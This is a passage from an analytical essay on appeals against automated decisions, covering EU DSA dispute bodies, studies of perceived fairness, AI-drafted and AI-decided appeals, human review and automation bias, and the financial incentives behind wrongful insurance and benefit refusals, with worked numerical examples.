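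The bigger weakness is compliance. Eder and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights, report that the final outcome matched the organisation's view in 64.9% of cases in 2025. The figure was close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so nothing had to change. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and fewer than 7% against Meta.

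Figures for Appeals Centre Europe are less clear. Its head told the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna in February 2026 that platforms had carried out about half of its decisions the year before (*Przybywa skarg na działania platform, pozasądowy organ ma pomóc*). Three months later, the Centre reported that platforms still did not supply consistent data. It knew of only a handful of implemented decisions among the more than 1,000 it had made on disputes from the three hate speech groups.

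Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, defends the system he helps to run. He argues that platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith, and that regulators can see from the decisions as a whole where moderation keeps failing. Some individuals do benefit, such as a Czech photographer who disputed the removal of a picture in December 2025 and had it back on Facebook by March. But evidence of a pattern helps future users more than it helps someone who has won and still cannot open her account.

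Sullivan and colleagues, who run or advise a working group of platforms, explain that lawmakers made the decisions non-binding because they feared that private bodies would replace the courts. The British financial ombudsman avoids much of that danger because its decision binds the bank only if the customer accepts it, and a customer who rejects it can still sue. This seems the better model for loans, benefits and jobs, where delay is harmful and few people can afford a lawsuit.

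The DSA's arrangements may change. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which outside researchers carried out, concluded in November 2026 that the system works but depends on clearer law and better cooperation. It examined problems including the exchange of case information, fees and the implementation of decisions. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that the Commission aims to finish a full evaluation by November 2027.

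### Whether feeling heard is evidence of justice

An institution might judge its appeal procedure by asking people whether they found it fair. Psychologists have studied what shapes their answers. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave 179 students a task with a goal. They asked some students for their views before setting the goal, others only afterwards, and the rest not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest. But those who spoke afterwards, too late to affect the goal, still rated it fairer than students who were never asked did. A feeling of control explained only part of the effect of having a voice.

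Being able to appeal does not always make automated decisions seem fairer. Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios (2020) ran an online experiment on Facebook moderation, comparing several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the forms made participants feel more in control or see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy. In their written appeals, participants disputed the decision, but they also objected to the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and the system's inconsistency, which a process for correcting one decision could not have settled.

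Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) found more encouraging results in a study of 267 people and an imaginary loan application. Explanations made participants think the bank had informed them more fairly, and the chance to appeal made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect. Later work in Yurrita Semperena's 2025 thesis did find that human involvement raised perceived fairness, but the effect depended on who the decision-maker was, what kind of model the institution used and where its data came from. The decisions in such scenarios don't affect participants' lives, so their ratings may differ from those of real applicants.

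The 1990 experiment shows why a high rating does not prove that a procedure is just. An agency could raise its scores with a text box that nobody reads. Abiri cites research showing that people more readily accept even unfavourable decisions when authorities give them clear explanations, a voice and respect. This is valuable when the decision is right, but a claimant who feels respected may also accept a wrong decision and drop an appeal that she should have won.

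Ratings still have some use. Claimants who say they could not understand the letter or were afraid to reply give direct evidence of a fault that nobody else can report. Low ratings are therefore more informative than high ones. To test whether reviewers respond to what people tell them, an agency could add invented appeals with decisive evidence to the queue and count how many succeed. If reviewers reject these appeals, the agency has a problem even if every real claimant felt heard.

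### Appeals written by AI

A language model can read a refusal letter, find the relevant rule and draft an appeal in a minute. It can also replace Rosa's two pages about her honesty with a sentence about her date of birth. This could help many people who now don't appeal. The health research organisation KFF found that people with plans from the US federal insurance marketplace appealed against fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023.

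An AI tool that drafts appeals can fluently invent facts and legal authorities, and the person who signs the appeal may not notice. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer.

The larger problem is the volume of appeals. In the earlier example of 1,000 refused benefit claims, 40 of the 50 wrongly refused claimants appealed, along with 100 others, and reviewers with a 10% error rate cut the number of wrong decisions to 24. If AI made appealing so easy that all 50 wrongly refused claimants appealed, along with 500 others, the same reviewers would correct 45 mistakes and add 50, leaving 55 wrong decisions. They would also have 550 cases to read instead of 140. Appeals reduced the number of wrong decisions in the earlier example partly because the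 effort of appealing discouraged people who had no case.

Making appeals harder again would restore that filter, but it would also deter people who are ill, busy or bad at forms. A better filter is to ask people which fact or rule they dispute and what supports their claim. Rosa can answer in one line. Reviewers can check a disputed payslip with the employer, which also guards against forged documents. They can also group appeals that raise the same point. Assistants could reduce the number of appeals if they read a person's file first and told them when their case was weak.

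### Appeals decided by AI

An institution that receives thousands of AI-written appeals will be tempted to have another model answer them, since it could reply at once in the person's own language, without fatigue affecting its work. The DSA does not allow platforms to decide internal complaints by automated means alone. Where the DSA does not apply, the case for automating appeals depends on whether the second system can catch the mistakes of the system that made the original decision.

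A second model's accuracy alone does not show how well it would judge appeals. Suppose it re-examines all 1,000 refusals and errs in 100 of them. If its errors are unrelated to the first model's, it will repeat about five of the 50 wrongful refusals and overturn the other 45. If it was trained on similar data, it might repeat 30 and overturn only 20, with its other 70 errors falling on claims that the first model had refused correctly. Its error rate is 10% in both cases, but it is a much worse judge of appeals in the second.

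Models from different companies can share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. An institution therefore cannot assume that a model from a second supplier will give an independent opinion. It should test that model on past cases that the first system is known to have got wrong. Even an independent model would probably refuse Aisha if it used the same faulty file.

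People also tend to distrust artificial judges. In two experiments, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) found that participants thought proceedings before an AI judge were less fair than those before a human judge. The gap shrank when the AI offered a hearing and gave a decision they could understand. This result may reassure an institution more than it should, for the same reason that a text box does.

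The safest division of work is to let software grant appeals but not reject them, so that nobody loses an appeal without a human having read it. Rosa's agency could have a program compare dates of birth, restore her payments the same day and send any appeal it would reject to a reviewer. The DSA would still require a platform to have staff supervise the approvals. The program would wrongly grant some appeals, and people would learn which claims it accepts, so the agency would have to check a sample of the approvals.

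## When a human should decide or review

Many governments want humans to review important automated decisions, not only when someone appeals. According to *The right to human decision* (2026), the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States have all endorsed a right to review by a human who has the final say.

Some supporters of human involvement think institutions owe people a human judgement, however accurate the software is. Others argue that human reviewers will catch the software's mistakes, but that argument depends on what reviewers do in practice.

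### Judging a person as an individual

Suppose Rosa's benefits agency also cuts payments when claimants miss an appointment. Its software accepts only two excuses, illness and bereavement. Rosa missed hers because the police had closed her street after a gas leak, and the form has no box for that. An official who hears this can see that her excuse is as good as the other two, even if nobody has offered it before.

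Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls the ideal behind this example individual justice. It requires the decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this ideal. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some decisions should depend on the merits of the individual case.
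2. A predictive model judges a person by what happened in past cases with similar features.
3. Adding more features makes the comparison group smaller, but the model still judges her as a member of a group.
4. Therefore a model alone cannot give her individual justice.

One objection is that people generalise too. A loan officer who trusts Aisha because she paid off her car is relying on what he has seen other borrowers do, and it is hard to see how else he could predict repayment. The argument from individual justice is therefore stronger when a decision concerns what someone did, why she did it and whether a rule should apply to her. For forecasts, it supports a more limited human role, such as a doctor noticing that Yaojun's blood disorder makes the usual inference from a vegan diet wrong.

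Language models weaken the argument in another way, because one could identify Rosa's account of the gas leak as a good excuse even though no programmer had listed it. But a model cannot be held responsible for that judgement. If an official rejects Rosa's excuse, she can ask him whether he would have accepted a flood, and his superiors can hold him responsible for his reply. An official could also take responsibility for a judgement drafted by a model, but only if he had considered it himself.

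Individual justice can also make decisions less consistent. In machine learning, "individual fairness" means that a system should treat similar people similarly. Binns (2020) points out that individual justice sounds similar but contradicts this principle, because it rejects comparing people. Two claimants with identical records may get different results once an official has listened to both. In his later article, Binns considers the inequity that can follow if institutions use human judgement unevenly. For example, if only confident claimants get to speak to an official, the others must choose from the two excuses the software lists.

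Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach give a different reason for involving humans. They argue that where society is already unjust, an algorithm on its own can't judge with enough nuance which cases are relevantly similar. For instance, two applicants may both have a three-year gap in their employment record, one because he was travelling and the other because local employers would not hire people like her. Deciding whether those gaps should count equally takes deliberation about justice, which they think only humans can do.

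### The case against a right to a human decision

An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, who then could not get federal housing assistance. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. By contrast, Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgement, which found defective pipes far less often.

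Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, mentions both cases and argues against a general right of this kind. He examines four possible grounds for it:

- Human decisions might be more accurate across the population.
- People might have an interest in taking part and offering reasons.
- Machine decisions might be too poorly reasoned or too little tailored to the individual.
- Automation might have harmful effects on society, such as shifts in power.

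He concludes that none of them supports a general right. On accuracy, he thinks machines can classify and predict with fewer errors, so the law should encourage better machines instead of replacing them with people. He doesn't accept that machines are always harder to understand, since human minds are opaque too. He is wary of appeals to dignity because the word has so many meanings. One survey found five in the opinions of US Supreme Court justices.

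Huq adds that every decision involves people, who choose the type of model, select and label its training data, and maintain it once it is running. A right to "some human involvement" would therefore protect nobody. To mean anything, the right has to require human judgement after the machine has classified a particular person. Its defenders then have to explain why the timing matters. Rosa's case suggests an answer, since the designers could not consider the gas leak before it happened.

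Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, instead of a right to a human decision. In statistics, a model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 70% of the people it gives a 70% chance of repaying a loan do repay. Huq's right also includes due process, privacy and equality. Due process is essential because someone in Catherine Taylor's position needs a person to look at her record, however well calibrated the background check is.

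Huq also accepts that institutions should not use machine decisions where there is no good measure of what the machine is meant to predict, as with some kinds of job performance, or where a decision requires a moral judgement. Under the second limit, an official would judge Rosa's excuse, so Huq and Binns disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. They differ mainly over high-volume predictions, for which Huq would improve the system first. He confines his argument to decisions by the state, although much of it would apply equally to a bank.

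The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* notes that AI has changed dramatically since Huq wrote. This strengthens his argument about capability, because software can now handle cases that do not fit a table of features, but it does little to show that institutions should leave moral judgements to software.

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, criticises lawmakers for insisting more on a human as the stakes rise, despite evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. She is right that high stakes alone do not favour humans, because they make both the mistakes a reviewer corrects and the mistakes a reviewer adds more important. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply to the general argument that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement. They think decisions about people involve special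 emotional and moral considerations, which is a stronger reason to have a human judge Rosa's excuse than to have one decide about Flint's pipes.

### Human and machine judges in experiments

Even if Huq is right, an institution might have a practical reason to employ human judges if people wouldn't accept a machine's ruling. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested this with American participants. In their first experiment, in September 2020, 1,710 people each read a story about a man called John Smith. Depending on the version, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version.

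The researchers varied three things at random: whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the judge had weighed the factors. They described both kinds of judge as highly competent. In the hearings before an algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants.

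| Change | Effect on fairness, first experiment | Effect on fairness, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Understandable decision instead of opaque | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, people rated an algorithm that offered a hearing and an understandable decision about as fair as a human who offered neither. But these features improved ratings of human judges about as much, so a human who offered both was still rated fairer than an algorithm that did. The gap between human and algorithm was no larger for the manslaughter sentence than for the camera, although sentencing involves a moral judgement and much higher stakes.

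Chen and colleagues then estimated which beliefs explained the gap. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29% and doubts about its thoroughness for 27%. The belief that it understood John less well accounted for only 12%, and the belief that he had less of a voice for 2%. These estimates adjust for trust in legal authorities and assume that nothing else shaped both the beliefs and the fairness ratings. The researchers call this assumption strong and say it cannot be verified with data.

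If the estimates are roughly right, people might come to accept machine judges as evidence of their accuracy grows. But the participants were reading about a stranger. The experiments also took place before most people had used a chatbot, so attitudes may have changed in either direction. And they concerned algorithms that replace judges, while many institutions use software to advise a human.

### What people do with a machine's advice

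Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and identified three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions that software makes alone. Others require officials to keep their discretion. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2016, when it held that a risk score could not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender could safely be supervised in the community. Still others require human involvement to be "meaningful", a standard that a court in Amsterdam found Uber had not met.

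All three policies rely on people to notice when the algorithm is wrong. Green argues that the evidence shows they mostly cannot. He also thinks such policies make matters worse by making faulty algorithms seem safe and letting vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. If an official has signed every decision, the agency can blame the official.

Reviewers can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A caseworker might see a payslip that contradicts the software's income figure and assume that the software has already taken it into account. A heavy workload encourages this, because reviewers can agree with one click but have to explain why they disagree.

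However, a caseworker may accept a wrong recommendation because the file contains no sign of the error, rather than because of automation bias. An agency could distinguish the two causes by giving the same 50 wrongly decided files to two groups of reviewers and showing only one group the recommendations. If the group without recommendations catches 30 errors and the group with them catches 20, the recommendations account for ten of the second group's 30 misses. Catching the other 20 errors would require better evidence, and telling reviewers to be more sceptical won't help.

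Reviewers can also fail by overriding sound advice. Green describes judges whose overrides of risk scores did harm. Overrides may also favour some people over others. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 25 people in each of two groups, and reviewers correct 15 of the refusals in one group and five in the other. The review has corrected 40% of the wrongful refusals overall, but it has left one group with ten and the other with 20, whereas the system had treated the groups alike.

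The most recent review of the court evidence, by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), found that algorithmic advice had little or no effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges evidently do not simply follow the software's recommendations. This is only partly reassuring, because large effects in opposite directions could cancel out in the average. If a score led judges to release 60 people they would have detained and detain 60 they would have released, the number in jail would not change. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also found important gaps in the research, including on how judges' individual characteristics affect their response to advice. Evidence about judges may therefore be of little use to a benefits agency in predicting how its own caseworkers will respond.

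### Reviewing everything or reviewing appeals

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong decisions she sees but also wrongly overturns 4% of the right ones. If she reviews everything, she corrects 20 decisions and wrongly overturns 38, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 68. Suppose instead she reviews only 100 appeals, which include all 50 wrong decisions. She again corrects 20 but wrongly overturns only two, so the number of wrong decisions falls from 50 to 32.

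| | All 1,000 decisions | 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 20 | 20 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 38 | 2 |
| Wrong after review | 68 | 32 |
| Share of her changes that were correct | 34% | 91% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases. What differs is how many right decisions she has the opportunity to spoil. If q is the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, c the share of those she corrects and s the share of right decisions she spoils, review reduces errors when

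qc > (1 − q)s, or q > s/(s + c).

For this reviewer the threshold is 0.04/0.44, or about 9%. Only 5% of all decisions are wrong, compared with 50% of the appeals. (The earlier rule for appeals, q > a, is the special case in which a reviewer errs equally often on right and wrong decisions.)

The last row of the table is relevant to automation bias. Suppose a reviewer changes a decision whenever she notices a certain warning sign, such as an odd date. When she reviews every decision, two-thirds of those with the sign are right, so she would do better to leave them alone unless she can find out more. In an appeal, the same sign is a good reason to reverse the decision. An institution therefore cannot assume that reviewers who rarely disagree with accurate software have automation bias, because they may have correctly learned that a slight doubt is not enough reason to overrule it.

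The calculation probably understates the benefit of appeals because it leaves out two advantages. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each of 1,000 decisions could spend 50 minutes on each of 100 appeals in the same time. The person appealing can also explain what went wrong.

But it also assumes that everyone with a wrong decision appeals. If only 20 of the 50 do, along with 50 people whose decisions were right, the reviewer corrects eight wrong decisions and changes two right ones to wrong, leaving 44 wrong decisions. Green considers review on request a weak safeguard, and it is weakest for people who do not know about the decision or are too ill to reply. An institution can help them by selecting some cases for review without waiting for a request. If it matches 100 claimants to payroll records by name alone and 15 of the matches are wrong, the same reviewer would correct six and change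 three or four right ones to wrong. That is a small gain, and phoning each claimant should produce a bigger one.

Reviewing every decision can still be worthwhile if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If all 1,000 decisions stop someone's benefit, this reviewer does more good than harm when wrongly stopping a payment is more than 1.9 times as bad as wrongly continuing it.

### Redesigning the reviewer's task

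An institution can try to raise the share of errors that reviewers catch, lower the share of right decisions they spoil, or both. When reviewers check every decision, spoiling fewer right ones matters far more. In the example, reducing the spoiled share from 4% to 2% prevents 19 mistakes. Correcting 19 more errors instead would require raising the share corrected from 40% to 78%. Training that only urges reviewers to question the software could therefore do harm. The calculations below show what each change could achieve under stated assumptions. Because the field evidence has gaps, an institution would still have to test any change with its own staff.

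**Judging before seeing the score.** Green discusses asking officials to form their own judgement before they see the algorithm's. The score then cannot influence that judgement, and any disagreement becomes visible, but the disagreement does not show who is right. Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewer, working alone, in 10%, with unrelated errors. In 1,000 cases they disagree 140 times, and the system is right in 95 of them. If the reviewer always prevails, wrong decisions rise from the system's 50 to 100. If a second person investigates the disagreements and settles 80% of them correctly, wrong decisions fall to 33, made up of 28 from the disagreements and five that the system and the reviewer both got wrong.

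The benefit comes from using disagreement to decide which cases deserve more work. It will be smaller if the reviewer and the system rely on the same faulty file, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. The method also requires 1,000 full assessments, so it suits decisions about custody or housing better than small refunds.

Human review can help when the reviewer has evidence the model lacked. Without new evidence, such as Aisha's bank statement, a reviewer has to outperform the software at the same task, usually with less time and less data. The person who investigated Catherine Taylor's background check found an error that the automated check had missed, though one case cannot show how often this works.

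Because a vivid story can sway a reviewer too much, the agency could ask her to record which new fact changed her mind and which part of the rule it affects. In Rosa's case, the reviewer would write that the date of birth on the payroll record belongs to another woman.

**Time and authority.** Nevada planned to use AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) reports that the aim was to cut the ruling process from three hours to five minutes. A referee signs the draft if they agree with it. Otherwise, they have to revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy.

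The investigation is meant to find faults in the software, which is sensible. But if the department investigates only disagreements, agreeing is always easier for the referee. It could investigate an equal number of rulings in which the referee agreed, and ask the same questions about both. It should also measure how long referees need to read a transcript, because nobody can check a summary of a two-hour hearing against the original in five minutes.

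Time is also a problem for private companies. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarises a 2025 Financial Times article in which Green noted that human overseers of systems such as Gmail's spam protection have tight schedules and many cases to review. He also doubted that people are good at deciding whether to ban an account, a problem that extra time would not necessarily solve.

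**Planted errors.** Besides adding invented appeals to the queue, an agency can mix cases with known answers into reviewers' ordinary work. Some should carry a wrong recommendation and others a correct one, so that the agency can measure both how often reviewers miss errors and how often they overturn correct recommendations. The cases should be fictitious, or the agency should withdraw them before anyone receives a decision letter.

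The test gives only rough estimates of the two rates in the formula. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 28% to 54%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Reviewers who spot an age of 240 may still miss a payroll record that belongs to someone else with the same name. Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert, but the agency would have to test that by comparing their performance on other cases with and without planted errors in the mix.

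**Monitoring overrides.** The agency should record each override, the reason for it and, where possible, whether it proved correct. The number of overrides alone is a poor measure of review quality. In the example, 38 of the reviewer's 58 changes are mistakes, yet changing 58 of 1,000 decisions (5.8%) looks about right for a system with a 5% error rate. A target for overrides would be even worse, because reviewers could meet it by changing decisions at random.

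Comparing overrides between groups can reveal selective leniency, as in the example with 15 corrections in one group and five in the other. Comparing them between reviewers can identify someone who never disagrees or who ignores the rule. But the 30 errors that the reviewer missed do not appear in a log of overrides, so the agency also needs to plant errors or check cases in which she agreed.

Green would require agencies to produce such evidence before they adopt an algorithm. They would have to justify using it at all, show that the proposed human oversight works, and then submit both justifications for public review and democratic approval. An agency that planned to have someone check every benefit refusal might have to publish figures like the 40% and 4% above. The public could then see that the checks would add more mistakes than they removed, and debate whether sparing 20 people a wrongful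 refusal was worth making 38 mistaken payments.

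## What institutions gain or lose from wrong refusals

Careful reviewers cost money, and some institutions also lose money when those reviewers find a mistake. An insurer that wrongly refuses an operation saves the cost of the operation, and a benefits agency that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money in its budget. How much they gain depends largely on how many people appeal. Aisha's bank, by contrast, loses money if it wrongly refuses her a mortgage, because it gives up the interest that a reliable borrower would have paid.

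### The payoff from a wrong refusal

The figures in this example are invented. An insurer saves 1,000 dollars each time it wrongly refuses a treatment. Of the people it wrongly refuses, 5% appeal. 80% of those appeals succeed, and the insurer then pays the 1,000 dollars after all. Each appeal costs it 300 dollars to handle, whatever the result.

Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 people a treatment that costs 1,000 dollars. Five appeal and four win. The insurer saves 96,000 dollars on the other 96 treatments and spends 1,500 on the appeals, so it gains 94,500, or 945 per wrong refusal. A regulator that wanted to remove this gain by penalising reversed refusals would have to charge 23,625 dollars for each of the four, about 24 times the cost of the treatment.

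If half the people appeal, 40 of them win. The insurer then keeps 60,000 and spends 15,000, so its gain falls to 450 per wrong refusal, and a penalty of 1,125 would remove it. In general, if S is the saving, a the share of people who appeal, r the share of appeals that succeed and k the cost of handling each one,

gain = S(1 − ar) − ak, and the penalty that removes it = gain/(ar).

| Share who appeal | Gain per wrong refusal | Penalty per reversal that removes it |
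|---|---|---|
| 5% | 945 | 23,625 |
| 20% | 780 | 4,875 |
| 50% | 450 | 1,125 |
| 91% | About 0 | About 0 |

When appeals increase tenfold, the institution's gain from wrong refusals falls by about half, but the necessary penalty falls by a factor of 21, from 23,625 dollars to 1,125. A legislature might agree to the lower amount but probably not the higher one. Penalties are therefore realistic mainly where appealing is easy.

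The insurer also has a reason to keep appeals difficult. If a confusing letter cuts the share of people who appeal from 50% to 5%, it saves the insurer 495 dollars per wrong refusal, even if nobody intended it to.

### Refusals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. More than half of those eligible choose Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed monthly sum for each member. The insurer profits if the member's care costs less than this sum, as a Georgetown University researcher explains in HealthDay's *She Struggled To Get A Lifesaving Drug* (2026). Many expensive treatments need the insurer's approval beforehand, which is called prior authorization.

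KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) has the latest full counts. Insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those. About 380,000 refusals, or 9.3%, were therefore reversed at least in part. If wrong refusals were appealed and reversed at these rates, and the saving and costs were those of the invented example, the insurer would gain 873 dollars per wrong refusal, and the penalty would have to be about 9,400 dollars to cancel that gain.

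An estimate of wrong refusals based on successful appeals is probably too high, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Also, some reversed refusals were not mistakes, because the request had lacked a document at first. APTA (2022), the American physical therapists' association, reports that experts in a federal review judged 13% of a sample of prior authorization refusals to be wrong.

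KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports an overturn rate of 67% for 2025. This figure covers only standard requests to the largest insurers, so it does not show that the rate has fallen.

Refusing care can also cost an insurer money later. HealthDay describes the case of Margaret Hvatum, who has an immune disorder and needs a drug that costs about $8,100 for four weeks. When her insurer, Humana, refused to pay for it, she missed several doses and developed an infection that put her in hospital, at a charge of more than $18,000. Humana refused to pay for the hospital stay too, but if it had paid, refusing the drug would have cost it more than it saved.

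### The nH Predict lawsuit

The overturn rate is especially high for nursing care after a hospital stay. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities made to 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients appealed 18% of refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the refusals that were appealed. The contractor naviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth, handled half of the requests. Insurers reversed 97% of its refusals that patients appealed.

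Insurers do not reverse every refusal that is contested. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests* reports an overturn rate of only 36% for long-term care hospitals. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, replied to the two reports that the cost and quality of care after hospital vary widely. According to Healthcare Dive, the investigators accept that their data cannot show whether refusals were inappropriate.

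UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, naviHealth software that estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing her with about six million others. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes the lead plaintiff's case. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

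The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed these refusals, and that about 90% of the appeals succeeded. With those rates and the invented costs, an insurer would gain 998 dollars from each wrong refusal of a 1,000-dollar treatment, and the penalty would have to be about 554,000 dollars to cancel that gain. The inspector general's appeal rate of 18% is far higher, but it concerns requests for admission, whereas Lokken's insurer stopped paying for a stay that had already begun.

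UnitedHealth Group calls nH Predict a "care support tool" and says that only physicians can refuse coverage (*Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*, 2026). Its care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care or refer a case to a physician. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that in 2023 naviHealth told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length or risk discipline. Although coordinators cannot refuse coverage themselves, such a target gives them a reason to refer a patient to a physician once the predicted days run out.

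In February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth had broken a promise in its policies that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians, how much it expected to save and how it evaluated and paid the staff involved. The company does not have to hand over the source code. The order also cites an October 2024 report in which the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations accused insurers of deliberately using prior authorization on such care to raise profits.

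No court has decided whether nH Predict replaced the physicians. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent everyone affected, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may move, because on 1 September the court gave the plaintiffs' experts until 14 October and invited proposals for extending the other deadlines (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

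*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, 2026) argues that UnitedHealth's customers overpaid for their insurance because they paid for decisions by physicians and did not get them. UnitedHealth's newest defence is the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts damages claims over prices filed with a regulator. If the overpayment argument succeeds, UnitedHealth could owe money to people who never appealed. That would change what it gains from wrong refusals much more than a penalty on reversals, which would not count refusals that people gave up contesting.

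### Contractors who share in the savings

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, requires prior authorization for only a few services. On 1 January 2026, it extended the requirement to more services in six states under a programme called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Private companies use AI and other software to review requests for services such as skin substitutes, nerve stimulator implants and some treatments for pain. The companies receive a share of the spending they prevent.

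If a company's share were 10%, it would earn 100 dollars each time its refusal of a 1,000-dollar treatment was not overturned, and nothing extra for approving a treatment that the patient needed. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs the programme, defends it by saying that these services are vulnerable to fraud and abuse. It also says that licensed clinicians make the final decision to refuse and that it adjusts the companies' payments for quality.

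Some evidence supports the official view that prior authorization can save money safely. KFF reports that an earlier Medicare programme for non-emergency ambulance journeys saved about 650 million dollars over four years and expanded nationwide after meeting its requirements, which included maintaining access and quality. But that programme did not test paying reviewers out of the savings. The clinicians in WISeR work for companies that earn more from refusals, so a lot depends on whether the quality adjustment is large enough to offset that incentive. No published evaluation yet shows what WISeR has saved or how many of its refusals were wrong.

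### Michigan's automated fraud findings

An institution can gain more than the disputed payment if it also collects a penalty. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system that searched for discrepancies between claimants' records and their employers'. For nearly two years it found people guilty of fraud without an employee examining the case. Like Australia's Robodebt, it sometimes spread earnings evenly over weeks in which the person had not worked. The agency sent claimants questionnaires, often through online accounts they no longer checked, and could treat a failure to reply as evidence of fraud.

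The claimant then had to repay the benefit with interest, plus a penalty of four times that amount. The state collected the money from people's wages and tax refunds. A person the system falsely accused of receiving 1,000 dollars too much would owe 5,000 dollars before interest. If the state collected everything it was owed, and the appeal figures from the invented example applied, it would gain an average of 4,785 dollars from each such accusation.

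A Michigan state review concluded that about 93% of 22,427 automated findings were wrong. A wider review put the error rate at 85% where the software acted alone and 44% where an employee was involved. The state refunded about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for due process violations, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

The settlement comes to about 960 dollars for each wrong finding in the first review, on top of the refunds, but it did not cover everyone. It came seven years after the agency stopped making the automated findings, and taxpayers paid for it. Officials who choose such a system may hardly notice a penalty unless it comes out of a budget they manage or they lose their jobs over it.

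### Changing the payoff

The table applies six remedies to the invented insurer, which starts with an expected gain of 945 dollars because only 5% of people appeal.

| Remedy | Gain afterwards | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 5,000 per reversal | 745 | The insurer has more reason to resist good appeals |
| 10% annual interest on payments six months late | 943 | Too small to deter |
| Fee of 500 for an outside reviewer, which the insurer pays on every appeal | 920 | It also pays when its refusal was right |
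| Automatic appeal against every refusal | −100 | Many more cases to review |
| Contractor's pay independent of refusals | 945 | The insurer still saves by refusing |
| Published reversal figures | Depends on how customers and regulators respond | Easy to misread |

A regulator could reduce the first difficulty by charging the full penalty only when an outside body reverses the refusal. The insurer would then be better off admitting a mistake early. Interest compensates people who receive money late, but it does not help a patient who went without treatment.

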